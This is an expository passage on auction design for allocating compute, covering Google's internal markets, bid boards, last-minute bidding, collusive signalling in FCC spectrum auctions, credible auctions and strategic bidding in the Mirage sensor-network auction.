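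### From sealed requests to prices

Running a real clock would have required a hundred teams to answer again and again as prices rose. Stokely and colleagues simulated it instead. For each request, a small program called a proxy looks at the current prices, finds the cheapest of the team's acceptable bundles, and asks for that bundle if it costs no more than the team's limit. Otherwise it asks for nothing. The auctioneer adds up the requests and raises the price of every resource in short supply by

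increase = min(α × excess demand, δ)

where α sets the speed and δ is the largest step allowed. Without the cap, prices often moved too fast at the start and too slowly at the end. The loop repeats until no resource is in short supply.

Suppose clusters X and Y each have 10 free machines, at opening prices of 2 in X and 2.50 in Y. Team D needs 8 machines in either cluster and will pay up to 40. Team E needs 6 machines in X and will pay up to 48. D's proxy picks X, where 8 machines cost 16 instead of 20, so demand in X exceeds supply by 4. With α at 0.25 and a cap high enough not to limit the increase, the price in X rises to 3. Eight machines would now cost D 24 in X but still 20 in Y, so its proxy switches to Y and the clock stops. D pays 20 and E pays 18, without either team needing to know that the other exists.

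With around 100 bidders and 100 resources, Stokely and colleagues' auction took only a few minutes to run, using unoptimised code. They rejected VCG because it is too hard to compute at scale and doesn't produce one price per unit. Their auction is guaranteed to end if each participant either only buys or only sells. If some teams do both in one request, it may run forever, although Stokely and colleagues consider the known examples of this contrived.

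The auction gains this speed by not searching for the most valuable allocation. Say a cluster has 10 machines. F needs 6 and will pay up to 60, G needs 6 and will pay up to 54, and H needs 4 and will pay up to 32. The best allocation serves F and H, for a total value of 92. But H drops out when the price passes 8 per machine. F and G still want 12 machines between them, so the price keeps rising until G drops out just above 9. F gets its 6 machines and the other 4 stay idle, so the auction achieves 65% of the possible value. No other single price would help, because any price low enough for H is also low enough for G.

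### Reserve prices that follow utilization

The clock has to start somewhere, and Google used the starting prices to push teams towards empty clusters. The reserve price for a unit of resource r was

reserve price = φ(utilization of r) × cost of r

where φ rises with utilization, is above 1 for crowded clusters and is at most 1 for underused ones. Stokely and colleagues wanted a big price gap between a cluster that was 99% full and one that was 80% full, and a small one between 40% and 15%, because there is little point in moving teams from one quiet cluster to another. These are the multiples of cost that two of their example curves give, with x for utilization.

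| Utilization | φ = exp(2(x − 0.5)) | φ = 1/(1.5 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 1.82 | 1.43 |
| 99% | 2.66 | 1.96 |

These reserve prices matter most when there are few bidders. If nobody competes for a resource, its price never rises during the auction, and the buyer pays the reserve price. The market then works like a price list with higher prices in busier places, which is still better than letting the only team that asked have the machines for free.

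### What happened in six auctions

Google ran six experimental auctions over several months. Prices rose where demand had exceeded supply. For one of the early auctions, Stokely and colleagues plot the new prices in 34 clusters against Google's previous fixed prices, on a scale that runs up to twice the old price.

Most requests to buy were for underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from overused ones. In the most expensive clusters, several large teams sold their quota and moved to less busy ones. Others paid a large premium to keep growing where they were, although the same resources were much cheaper elsewhere. Moving means rebuilding software, which takes some teams more work than others. This is probably the best argument for the market, since an administrator who ordered teams to move would have had to guess how much work each move would take.

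Stokely and colleagues also measured the gap between winning bidders' limits and the amounts they paid or received, as a percentage of those amounts. These are the figures for the last three auctions.

| Auction | Median gap | Mean gap | Share of trades settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.92% | 6.1% | 58.9% |
| Second from last | 0.25% | 20.8% | 88.2% |
| Last | 0.09% | 2.0% | 50.0% |

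They read the falling median as a sign that users were learning the market. It also suggests that the limits were not the teams' true values. If they had been, half of the winners in the last auction would have gained less than a thousandth of the price, which is hard to believe when some teams were paying large premiums to avoid a move. The website showed preliminary prices while bidding was open, and a simpler explanation is that teams entered limits close to those prices. The mean was more erratic, partly because some sellers set very low minimums and relied on competition to get them a fair price.

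The bids can't be used to measure how efficient the auctions were. Half of the trades in the last auction failed, and we can't know how many of those teams valued the resources above the final price but had set their limits too tightly. Stokely and colleagues report "significant improvements in overall utilization", but give no before-and-after figures and had no comparable group of clusters that stayed on manual quotas. Teams may also have moved because the reserve prices had made crowded clusters expensive, in which case a well-chosen price list might have worked as well as the auction.

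### How teams could have gamed it

Because everyone paid the same unit price, buyers could use demand reduction, bidding for less than they wanted in order to keep the price down. Similarly, a team with a lot of quota in a busy cluster could offer only part of it to keep up the price of what it sold. Both tactics work best when few others are bidding, which was probably the case in some of the markets, since there were about as many resources as bidders.

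Because teams could see preliminary prices, they had a reason to bid late. A team that entered its request just before the deadline hid its demand from rivals, and those who had set their limits only slightly above the displayed price would lose. A team with many jobs in a cluster might also have been able to lower the reserve price by pausing some of them before Google measured utilization. On the steeper curve above, a fall in utilization from 80% to 40% cuts the reserve price by more than half, although the team benefits only if competition doesn't drive the price back up.

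Stokely and colleagues observed some strategic behavior. In the early auctions, some bidders entered arbitrarily low limits, hoping that nobody else would want the resources and that Google would sell its surplus without a reserve price. As prices diverged, teams also got better at profiting from price differences between auctions. Google responded with stricter internal budgeting to discourage hoarding, but Stokely and colleagues left a proper study of the problem for later.

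### Google's market in 2026

It isn't clear what happened to the 2009 system. Former employees told Bloomberg that Google Brain's researchers used to spend credits on chips, but their account doesn't connect those credits to the 2009 market. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer market for the chips that Google uses to train AI models, and it doesn't cite the 2009 paper. It describes the traditional method as fixed pools of chips that managers reassign every quarter or half-year, so the older market evidently did not end quotas for these chips.

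The new market clears about once a minute and allocates several hundred thousand chips. Software bids for each team based on the team's credits and the order of its queue, and most users don't change the settings. A computer then searches directly for the price at which a clock auction would stop. Each team gets as many chips as its bid will buy at that price, up to the number it needs. Suppose there are 100 chips, and three teams bid 60, 30 and 20 credits and need 80, 20 and 50 chips. The price is 1 credit per chip, and the teams get 60, 20 and 20 chips.

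Google's market no longer uses bundles. It prices only the chips, and teams receive processors and memory in proportion. Each type of chip has a single worldwide market, because separate markets in each location were too thin and their prices were volatile. As a result, in about 10% of cases a team gets quota but finds that the location it needs is congested.

Prices differ somewhat between business units because some own chips from earlier purchases. A unit that owns 60 chips and buys 40 more at 5 credits spreads the cost over all 100, so its teams pay 2 credits per chip. A job worth 3 credits per chip can then run in that unit while a job worth 4 waits in a unit that owns no chips, where the price is 5.

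Sivan and colleagues compare the market with quotas, which the earlier paper did not do. In two pools of similar size with the same type of chip, average occupancy was 93% in the market and 75% under fixed allocation. Jobs that ran only because chips happened to be free took up 5.67% of the market pool and 33.5% of the fixed-allocation pool, so work with an official priority took up about 87% and 42%. The difference is large, but teams were not assigned to the pools at random, and the market is meant for flexible work that can tolerate interruptions. Occupancy also does not measure the value of the work.

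They also prove that the market is efficient in the sense that no other allocation could make one team better off without hurting another. The proof assumes that no team is big enough to affect prices, which rules out demand reduction.

Sivan and colleagues worry more about two other ways to game the system. One uses the exchange rate between business units. Each unit issues its own credits, and the company fixes the unit's total purchasing power. If a unit has purchasing power of 100 per hour and issues 1,000 credits per hour, each credit is worth 0.1. Suppose a team saves 10,000 credits, worth 1,000 in total, and its unit then cuts the issue to 100 credits per hour. Each new credit is worth 1, and if the old ones rise with it, the team's savings are now worth 10,000. Google could let each credit keep the value it had when issued, which Sivan and colleagues expect would confuse users, or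 shrink the teams' balances, which they expect would anger users.

The other trick works because teams pay only for jobs that run. A team can submit a job that needs every chip of one type in one location, and program it to fail immediately if it starts. The bid raises the price for everyone else, and the team pays nothing. Teams must be able to afford their bids for two hours, which limits such bids but doesn't make teams pay for them. Charging teams for the chips they are allocated would fix this, but they might then pay for chips that the scheduler never let them use. VCG payments are another possible remedy, though they are harder to explain than a single price. For now, Google has a policy against deliberately disrupting other teams.

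## Public bid boards, sealed bids and trust in the auctioneer

Teams in Google's 2009 market could see preliminary prices while bidding was open, which gave them a reason to enter their requests late. Every operator has to decide how much bidders can see before and after the auction clears, and whether names appear next to the bids. For example, an operator could keep all bids sealed until clearing and then publish the whole list with names, or run a board that shows every current bid but never who made it. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) reports that auctioneers of art and wine typically announce the final price but hide the winner's name. One argument for hiding the name is that members of a bidding ring are more tempted to break their agreement if the others can't find out who did it.

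### What bidders learn from a board

Suppose A values a single block at 10 credits, B at 8 and C at 6, and the winner pays its own bid. With sealed bids, A has to guess how far below 10 to bid. On a public board, A can start low and raise its bid whenever another team passes it, so it gets the block for slightly more than 8. The result is close to that of a clock auction, and a team that has never bought compute can see roughly what it costs.

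A board that shows every bid also lets teams check the operator's work. Each team can confirm that its own bid is there and recalculate who should win and at what price.

The drawback of a public board is that a serious bid shows rivals exactly what they have to beat. A rival may decide that competing isn't worth the trouble, or may wait to bid until the first team has no time to respond. Mirage, the sensor-network auction, switched from open to sealed bids. A public board can also help bidders fix prices, because each can check that the others are keeping to the agreement.

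### Bidding in the last minute

*Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) compared auctions on eBay and Amazon from late 1999 and early 2000. On both sites, a bidder entered a maximum, and software raised the bidder's visible bid only as far as needed to stay ahead. eBay auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon extended an auction until ten minutes had passed without a bid. The sample had 240 auctions from each site, half for computers and half for antiques.

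| | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders whose last bid came in the final hour | 20% | 7% |
| Computer auctions with a bid in the last five minutes | 40% | about 3% |
| Antiques auctions with a bid in the last five minutes | 59% | about 3% |
| Auctions with a bid in the last minute | 89 of 240 | 1 of 240 |

Bidding late can lower the price a team pays, even under the second-price rule that both sites used. The proof that a team can never do better than to bid its value under this rule assumes that rivals' bids are fixed, but on a public board rivals can react. Suppose a rival would pay up to 8 credits but enters 5 and raises its bid only when someone passes it. If team A bids 10 early, the rival raises its bid to 8 and A pays 8, but if A waits until the last few seconds, it pays 5 because the auction ends before the rival can respond.

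Experts have another reason to wait to bid. An antiques dealer who bids early tells everyone that the piece is genuine, which probably explains why antiques attracted more late bids than computers on eBay. By bidding early, a team known for careful hardware testing could similarly tell others that a new cluster works well.

A bid placed at the last moment may not arrive in time. A service that placed late bids for eBay users reported that 4.5% of those bids failed to get through in September 2000. Roth and Ockenfels show that bidders may still all prefer to bid late, because each gains when a rival's bid fails to arrive. The seller loses, and so does the bidder with the highest value if its own bid fails.

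More experienced bidders bid later on eBay and slightly earlier on Amazon, which suggests that they were responding to each site's ending rule. But sellers and buyers had chosen their site, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) used controlled experiments to remove this problem and found that the ending rule alone could produce the difference in timing.

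An operator who wants a public board can therefore extend the deadline after each late bid. It can also use an activity rule, which limits later bidding by teams that hold back early. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, give the formula that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses when it sells radio licences:

eligibility in the next round = min(current eligibility, current activity ÷ required percentage)

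Suppose a team may bid on up to 100 units and must be active on 80% of them to keep its full eligibility. If it is active on only 40, it may bid on at most 50 in the next round. A weakness of activity rules is that a bidder can keep its eligibility by bidding on things it doesn't want. A consultant to the telephone company GTE described GTE's team doing this in an early FCC auction to hide which licences it valued most.

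### Coded bids in the US spectrum auctions

The FCC has auctioned licences since 1994, usually by selling many at once in rounds. Bidding on all of them stays open until a round passes with no new bids. In the early auctions, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name after each round. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) examines an auction of 1,479 licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. The licences covered 493 markets, each with its own number.

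USWest and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of $287,000 since round 24. USWest apparently chose the last three digits to show McLeod that this bid was a response to its bidding on Rochester. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to take Waterloo back, $58,000 more than its earlier bid, and it bid on Rochester once more in round 62. USWest then bid $62,378 for another licence that McLeod wanted, in Marshalltown, Iowa. It also raised its bid for Rochester and won that licence.

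Coding a message in the last three digits of a bid costs almost nothing, since those digits change the bid by less than $1,000. Sometimes a bidder withdrew a coded bid, so that the rival got the message but could have its licence back at the old price. A compute auction that accepts bids with several decimal places would allow similar codes.

Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids and confirmed 37 episodes of retaliation. The retaliating bidder won the licence it was after in 12 of the 23 episodes with codes and 7 of the 14 without. Both rates are about half, so the codes may not have mattered much. When a company loses its lead on one licence and immediately attacks its rival on another, the rival can usually guess why, even without a code.

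Only 6 of the 153 registered bidders used these tactics regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum by population covered. For the two groups of licences open to all companies, they paid $2.50 per resident, while other bidders paid $4.34. Licences won directly after a threat were not noticeably cheaper than others. Cramton and Schwartz think this comparison is misleading, because bidders make threats where competition is strongest, and the possibility of retaliation can lower prices everywhere. This is plausible, but the six bidders could also have paid less for other reasons. Cramton and Schwartz make no claims about what any bidder intended.

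### How the FCC changed its rules

The FCC first responded by making bidders choose amounts from a menu instead of typing them in. The menu typically listed the minimum acceptable bid and eight higher bids, spaced at intervals of about 10% of the minimum. This removed the codes and prevented typing errors, such as the extra zeros that had multiplied some bids by ten. The FCC also limited withdrawals.

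Companies could still retaliate. In a 2006 auction, T-Mobile had been the high bidder on a licence covering Hawaii for more than 50 rounds when a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. T-Mobile regained the high bid on Hawaii and in the same round bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was the high bidder. T-Mobile never bid on Columbia in any other round. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia in the next round and stopped bidding on Hawaii.

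The FCC had considered hiding bidders' names in that auction, but decided to do so only if competition looked weak, meaning that bidders were together eligible to buy less than three times the amount on sale. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public. In 2008 the FCC hid the names until the end of the auction and published only the high bid for each licence after each round.

Bajari and Yeo compared bidding in four large auctions. A bid above the minimum can be a way to signal or intimidate.

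| Auction | Amounts that bidders could enter | Names during bidding | Bids above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | any | public | 48.7% |
| 2000–01 | menu of nine | public | 1.1% |
| 2006 | menu of nine | public | 1.5% |
| 2008 | menu of one to three | hidden | 0.03% |

Part of this drop is automatic, because a shorter menu offers fewer ways to bid above the minimum. Bajari and Yeo also counted episodes of apparent retaliation, which fell from 38 in 2006 to 17 in 2008 by their strictest definition and from 317 to 275 by their loosest. But bidders in 2008 couldn't see whom to retaliate against, so many of the 275 were probably coincidences, and the 317 must include some too. The licences, companies and opening prices also differed between the auctions. Bajari and Yeo conclude only that the evidence is consistent with less collusion.

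Some bidders wanted the names to stay public. MetroPCS argued that small companies need to know who else is bidding to convince their lenders that a licence is worth the price. Cramton, writing for AT&T, argued that anonymity would make the auction less efficient, even though he had helped document the coded bids.

For a later clock auction, the FCC proposed publishing supply, total demand and prices for each category of licence, and considered keeping bidders' names secret until bidding closed (*Summary of Competitive Bidding Procedures*, a legal briefing). If a compute auction did the same, teams could learn about prices without knowing whom to threaten. A large team could still use total demand to work out when asking for fewer blocks would end the auction.

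### Boards for buying GPUs

Several companies now run or plan public markets for GPU time. In an August press release, Fluence (2026), a Swiss company that rents out GPUs, announced auctions for reserved clusters. Buyers can post what they need and let providers bid, or providers can list clusters and let buyers bid. Anyone can browse market activity, but only companies that Fluence has reviewed can post or bid. Fluence describes buyers' and providers' identities as "controlled until the deal stage". When someone accepts a bid, both sides get a record of the price, service terms, rental dates and bid history, which they use to write a contract. Fluence hasn't specified whether a bid is binding before then, or whether bidders can see competing bids.

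Compute Exchange, founded in 2024, has firmer rules about commitment, at least as Network World's *Compute Exchange aims to disrupt AI compute access with auction-based platform* described its first public auction in early 2025. A buyer posts the configuration it wants as a legally binding bid and learns immediately whether the system is matching it to a provider. Nobody can cancel in the period after open bidding, which includes a two-hour window for buyers to raise their prices. All providers have accepted the same service agreement, and the company connects buyers with them after the auction closes.

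The name "no-cancel period" implies that buyers can cancel bids during the open period before it. If so, they can post high bids early to discourage rivals and then withdraw them. The no-cancel period prevents this near the end, when bids matter most. But the two-hour window has a fixed end, so buyers who can see or infer the current price have the same reason to wait as eBay bidders did.

San Francisco Compute's *Design Your Own Compute Market*, a set of workshop notes, describes a market more like a stock exchange, where AI companies, data centres and speculators could all post offers. A buyer could leave a standing bid of $1.50 an hour with a job attached, and the job would run whenever the price fell that low. A company that had bought a month of 25,000 GPUs could sell back a week if its code wasn't ready. The notes also mention order books, which are lists of standing offers to buy and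 sell. They present these features as design goals and don't specify when an offer becomes binding or what traders can see. If the order book were public, rivals could tell from a large standing bid that someone had a big job waiting and how much they would pay.

Fluence's chief executive claims that its auctions will give buyers a real view of market prices, and Compute Exchange's chief executive makes a similar promise of transparency. Both promises depend on the bids being real. When a marketplace hides bidders' names, buyers have to trust the company that the competing offers they see came from real bidders.

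### How an auctioneer can cheat

Suppose a team wins a sealed second-price auction with a bid of $100, and the auctioneer charges it $99. The winner can't tell whether the second-highest bid was $99, or was $60 and the auctioneer lied about it. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. Publishing the price afterwards doesn't help much, because each loser may think that another loser bid $99.

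Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder could detect. They assume that the auctioneer communicates privately with each bidder and wants revenue. In their main case there is a single item for sale, only the winner pays, and each bidder knows its own value. The values are independent and come from the same distribution, with cumulative probability F and density f, for which

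v − (1 − F(v)) ÷ f(v)

rises with v. Under these conditions, no auction that maximises expected revenue can be sealed-bid, strategyproof and credible all at once. It can have any two of these properties:

| Auction (with the best reserve price) | Sealed-bid | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

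The conflict arises because the winner's price in a strategyproof auction has to depend on the other bids. In a sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer sees all the bids before setting the price, but the winner knows only its own. The auctioneer can therefore charge the highest price that any possible set of rival bids would justify. It can't overcharge this way in a pay-as-bid auction, because the winner knows its own bid and pays that amount.

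An ascending auction protects the winner by hiding the winner's value from the auctioneer. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the best reserve price 0.5. The last rival drops out at 0.6, but the auctioneer pretends the rival is still bidding and lets the price rise to 0.7. The remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, so the bidder stays in with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The expected revenue is 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, less than the 0.6 an honest auctioneer would have received. This kind of cheating would raise expected revenue only at prices below 0.5, which the reserve price already rules out.

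The theorem covers only auctions that maximise revenue. Offering a block at a fixed price and drawing lots among the teams that accept meets all three conditions, but often gives the block to the wrong team. Akbarpour and Li add that their results would need only small changes if the auctioneer also cared about the bidders' welfare. Favouritism is harder to prevent. In a sealed pay-as-bid auction, an administrator who wants a friend's team to get the block can tell the highest bidder that somebody bid more.

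Another difficulty arises when the operator could use the machines itself. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that when only the seller knows its cost, even the best pay-as-bid auction isn't credible, although an ascending auction can be. Suppose the operator could get 3 credits of value from running its own job, and its best rule, set in advance, is to refuse bids below 6. If the highest bid is 5, the operator prefers to sell, and nobody can tell that it broke its own rule. Bidders who expect this will offer less.

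These problems have affected real markets. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally announce fake bids to suggest more demand. In online advertising, some auctioneers raised the minimum price after seeing the bids. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) write in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* that the desire for transparency led major advertising exchanges to switch from second-price to pay-as-bid auctions.

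A public board showing every bid would reveal if the auctioneer made up a price, but it wouldn't reveal whether a listed bidder was real. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) analyses auctions in which bidders see one another's actions correctly but the auctioneer can still enter its own bids. Inside a company, the operator could publish the bidders' names after the auction clears, so that any team could ask the supposed runner-up whether it really bid.

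### Sealing bids without trusting the operator

The simplest way to keep bids sealed is to send them to a server that everyone trusts. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a demonstration in which AI agents negotiate a hotel booking through such a server. The buyer's maximum and the hotel's minimum go to a fixed program, which checks whether a deal is possible, so that neither language model can reveal its side's limit.

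Even a server that never discloses a bid can leak information through its answers. If a hotel's secret minimum price is a whole number of dollars from $101 to $164, an agent that can keep changing its offer can find it with six yes-or-no answers. Cognizant, an information-technology company, reports that its program restricts repeated negotiations over the same booking for this reason. A compute auction with a secret reserve price would need a similar limit. Users also still have to trust whoever runs the server.

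Commit-and-reveal lets bidders rely less on trusting the auctioneer. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. It is infeasible in practice to recover the text from the string or to find a second text that gives the same string.

1. Each team picks a long random number, combines it with its bid and publishes the hash of the two together.
2. After the deadline, each team publishes its bid and its random number.
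3. Everyone recalculates the hashes, which shows whether any team has changed its bid, and works out the winner and the price.

Without the random number, a rival could hash every plausible bid and look for a match. If bids are whole credits from 0 to 100, that takes 101 attempts.

Commit-and-reveal fails if somebody refuses to open a bid. In the earlier second-price auction for one block, A bids 10, B 8 and C 6. The operator secretly enters two bids, 9 and 11. After the teams have opened theirs, it opens the 9 and keeps the 11 closed, so A pays 9 instead of 8. If A had bid 12, the operator would have opened both and charged 11. The hashes keep the operator from changing its bids, but it can still choose which ones to open after seeing everyone else's.

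Ferreira and Weinberg solve this by requiring a deposit with every hash, which the bidder loses if it doesn't open its bid. In the example, the operator gains 1 credit by not opening the bid of 11, so it would lose credits overall with any deposit above 1. Lost deposits have to go to someone other than the operator, or the operator would be paying itself. If the operator enters a single bid and always opens it, that bid works like a reserve price chosen in advance, so the operator gains nothing on average if it has already set the best reserve price. However, a team also loses its deposit if its connection fails when it has to open its bid, and large deposits exclude teams with few credits.

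This gives a two-round auction that is strategyproof, maximises revenue and leaves the auctioneer no reason to cheat. It doesn't contradict Akbarpour and Li, because it assumes that the auctioneer lacks the computing power to break the hashes. Very high values must also be rare enough, since an occasional enormous bid could make it worthwhile for the auctioneer to plant many fake bids and lose the deposits on them. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) drops this condition by combining hashes with a rising price, but its auction takes more rounds.

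*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) has bidders send their messages over a channel that all participants can read. Inside a company, a bid board could serve as this channel. It would show only hashes of the bids until the deadline, so teams could count the bids without reading them, and the operator couldn't show different lists to different teams.

The guarantee is weaker for many kinds of compute auction. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), Ganesh and Zhang extended the deposit auction to several items, but only where the groups of bidders that can win together form a structure called a matroid. An auction of four identical blocks to teams that want one each meets this condition, because any four teams can win. The condition fails if one team needs all four blocks and two others need two each, because the operator can serve either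 the large team or both smaller ones.

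## Bidding for blocks of time and bundles of machines

Demand for compute is often all-or-nothing. A training job that runs on sixty-four machines needs all of them at once, usually for many consecutive hours. A team that has to bid for each machine separately may win only fifty and pay for machines it can't use. Economists call this risk the exposure problem. Ng (2011), in *Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems*, compares it to buying the left shoe in one auction and the right shoe in another. Bidding for each hour separately carries the same risk, because losing one hour in the middle interrupts the job.

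A combinatorial bid removes this risk for the team, which gets the whole bundle or pays nothing. The operator then has to work out which bids fit together.

### Finding the best set of bids

Suppose each bid i asks for nᵢ machines during a fixed set of hours and offers vᵢ credits. Let xᵢ be 1 if the bid wins and 0 if it loses. With N identical machines, the operator's problem is to choose the winners so as to

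maximise Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ

subject to Σᵢ nᵢxᵢ ≤ N in every hour

where the second sum runs over the bids that include the hour in question.

Thirty bids allow about a billion combinations of winners and losers, and each extra bid doubles the number. If every bid is for the same single hour, a program can avoid checking every combination by going through the bids one at a time and recording the best total value for each number of machines used. With 30 bids and 148 machines, that takes fewer than 5,000 steps. This shortcut stops working when bids cover different blocks of time that partly overlap, because the program would need a record for every pattern of free machines over the whole period.

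The general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Optimization software can often rule out most combinations without checking them, so a moderate number of bids may clear in seconds. But an operator who has promised hourly results can't be sure of meeting the deadline when there are the most bids.

### Greedy clearing

A greedy algorithm gives up on finding the best set and settles for a reasonable one:

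1. Divide the value of each bid by the number of node-hours it asks for.
2. Sort the bids from the highest value per node-hour to the lowest.
3. Go down the list, accept each bid that still fits and skip the others.

The greedy algorithm takes almost no time to run, and it sometimes finds the best answer. In the earlier example with 10 machines, F offered 60 credits for 6 machines, G offered 54 for 6 and H offered 32 for 4, and a clock auction left 4 machines idle. The greedy algorithm accepts F at 10 credits per machine, skips G because only 4 machines are left, and accepts H. The total is 92 credits, the most any allocation can achieve.

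If G and H instead want 5 machines each and offer 48 and 47 credits, the greedy algorithm still accepts F first. Neither G nor H fits into the remaining 4 machines, so the total is 60 credits, whereas accepting both of them instead of F would have given 95. The loss can be much larger. If there are only a hundred machines, a bid of 2 credits for one machine beats a bid of 190 credits for all hundred, because it offers more per machine.

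### Mirage's 148 sensors

The best record of how people exploit greedy clearing comes from Mirage, an auction that allocated time on a wireless sensor network at an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes the auction's first four months. The network had 97 sensors of one type and 51 of another, and researchers around the United States used it for experiments. The auction opened on 9 December 2004. By 8 April 2005, it had received 322 bids and allocated 312,148 node-hours, about 73% of the total for the period, to 11 active research projects of the 18 registered.

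Each bid specified a maximum payment in credits, a number of sensors, a list of acceptable sensors, a duration of up to 32 hours, an earliest and a latest start, and a range of radio frequencies. For example, a user could offer up to 99 credits for any 64 sensors from a list of 100, for 4 consecutive hours, starting between 6 and 24 hours from now. There are about 2 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 64 sensors from 100, so this format saves users from listing every acceptable combination, but it also gives the auctioneer many more combinations to consider.

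The auction cleared every hour with the greedy algorithm, and winners paid what they had bid. At first it sold time up to 72 hours ahead. Every hour, the nearest hour expired, a new one was added at the far end of the window, and any unsold time in between stayed on sale.

Demand peaked in the days before major conference deadlines, when nearly all the sensors were busy and the median price per node-hour rose exponentially. Ng and colleagues had started with a design they knew wasn't strategyproof, because nobody had a strategyproof design for repeated auctions of bundles and they wanted to see what users would do.

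### Three tactics in the open auction

Until 28 March 2005, every user could see all outstanding bids. When few people were bidding, some users offered much less than they had at busier times, and one frequently bid 1 or 2 credits when there were no other bids. Low bids do little harm if nobody else wants the sensors and the operator doesn't need the revenue, but another user may bid before the auction clears.

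In theory, users would then keep raising their bids until the one who valued the sensors most had won, but most users bid once and logged out, and some came back a second time to change their bid. Suppose a user who values a block at 100 credits sees no other bids, bids 2 and logs out. Someone who values the block at 10 can then win it by bidding 3. According to Ng, only a few users stayed online long enough to make last-minute changes and narrowly beat the others. On eBay, software raises a user's bid automatically, but Ng and colleagues doubted that this would work for bundles, because the software might have to run the whole clearing algorithm itself to find out how much to bid.

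The most damaging tactic, which the designers had not anticipated, was to request shorter blocks. Near the deadline for the SenSys conference, users had booked every sensor for the full 72-hour window, so the only new supply was the one hour added to the end of the window each hour. A request for 32 hours had to wait for 32 new hours to accumulate, but a request for 16 hours could take the first 16, and the longer request then had to start waiting again. The longer request lost even if it offered a hundred times as much per node-hour, because there were never enough free hours for the auctioneer to consider it.

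A user who needed 32 hours could respond by asking for two 16-hour blocks, but someone else could then ask for an 8-hour block. Competition like this pushed winning blocks down to 2 hours. Anyone whose experiment needed longer had to win many small auctions in a row, and losing one could make the blocks they had won worthless, a problem that combinatorial bids should have prevented.

Mirage's users mostly knew one another, but Ng reports that some of them gamed the auction anyway, and that many others began to do the same once they saw that it worked.

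### Sealed bids and a longer window

On 29 March, the designers sealed the bids and changed the window. Users could no longer look at rivals' bids and adjust their own, or bid 1 credit when they saw no other bids. But winners still paid what they bid, so users had a reason to bid less than their values. They could also estimate the competition from past winning bids, which stayed public.

Ng and colleagues report that the new auction significantly reduced underbidding and repeated revision. Their data cover only eleven days of the auction, all in the run-up to the SenSys deadline. Few users would have expected to win with a bid of 1 credit in those days even with an open board, so it's hard to tell how much of the change was due to sealing the bids.

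The new window fixed the problem of shorter blocks. Sealing the bids hadn't, since a user doesn't need to see other bids to know that a shorter request will fit sooner. The auctioneer now sold time up to 104 hours ahead, but every job still had to start within the next 72. Because the longest block was 32 hours, a job of any length could finish within the window even if it started at the last permitted time. A 16-hour and a 32-hour request now had their first chance at the same moment, and the one with the higher value per node-hour won.

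### One job in three bids

Users soon found a tactic that worked against sealed bids too. Ng and colleagues call it the auction sandwich attack. In their example from 2 April 2005, four days after the change, user U1 wanted all 97 sensors of the more numerous type for 4 hours. A rival, U2, had already bid for all 97 for 32 hours.

| User | Bid (credits) | Sensors | Hours | Node-hours | Credits per node-hour |
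|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U2 | 1,590 | 97 | 32 | 3,104 | 0.51 |
| U1 | 130 | 40 | 4 | 160 | 0.81 |
| U1 | 5 | 24 | 4 | 96 | 0.05 |
| U1 | 1 | 33 | 4 | 132 | 0.008 |

The greedy algorithm took U1's bid of 130 first, because it had the highest value per node-hour. That left 57 sensors, so U2's bid no longer fit, and U1 got the 57 for 6 credits. Past winning bids suggested that everyone else also wanted all 97 sensors, and if so, nobody else could compete for the remaining ones.

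In total, U1 paid 136 credits for 388 node-hours, or 0.35 per node-hour, and beat U2's bid of 0.51. A single bid for all 97 sensors would have needed 199 credits to win. Ng and colleagues' paper gives U2's bid as 0.0512 credits per node-hour, but this is a slip, and Ng's thesis gives 0.512. At the lower figure, U1 could have won with a single bid and would have had no reason to split it.

U1 could have paid much less, 4 credits in total. A bid of 3 credits for one sensor for 4 hours comes to 0.75 per node-hour, which also beats U2. Once one sensor is taken, no bid for all 97 can fit, so a second bid of 1 credit could have won the other 96. This approach is riskier because a rival who needs 96 sensors or fewer could take the rest. U1's actual bids left room only for rivals who needed at most 57.

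These bids also weaken one of Ng and colleagues' arguments for using an auction. They found that bids per node-hour varied by more than four orders of magnitude, and concluded that users valued the sensors very differently. But U1's highest bid was 107 times the lowest, and both were for parts of the same job. Bids of 1 or 2 credits on an empty board also widened the range. The rise in prices before deadlines is better evidence that the value of the sensors varied, at least over time.

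### Would the repairs have worked?

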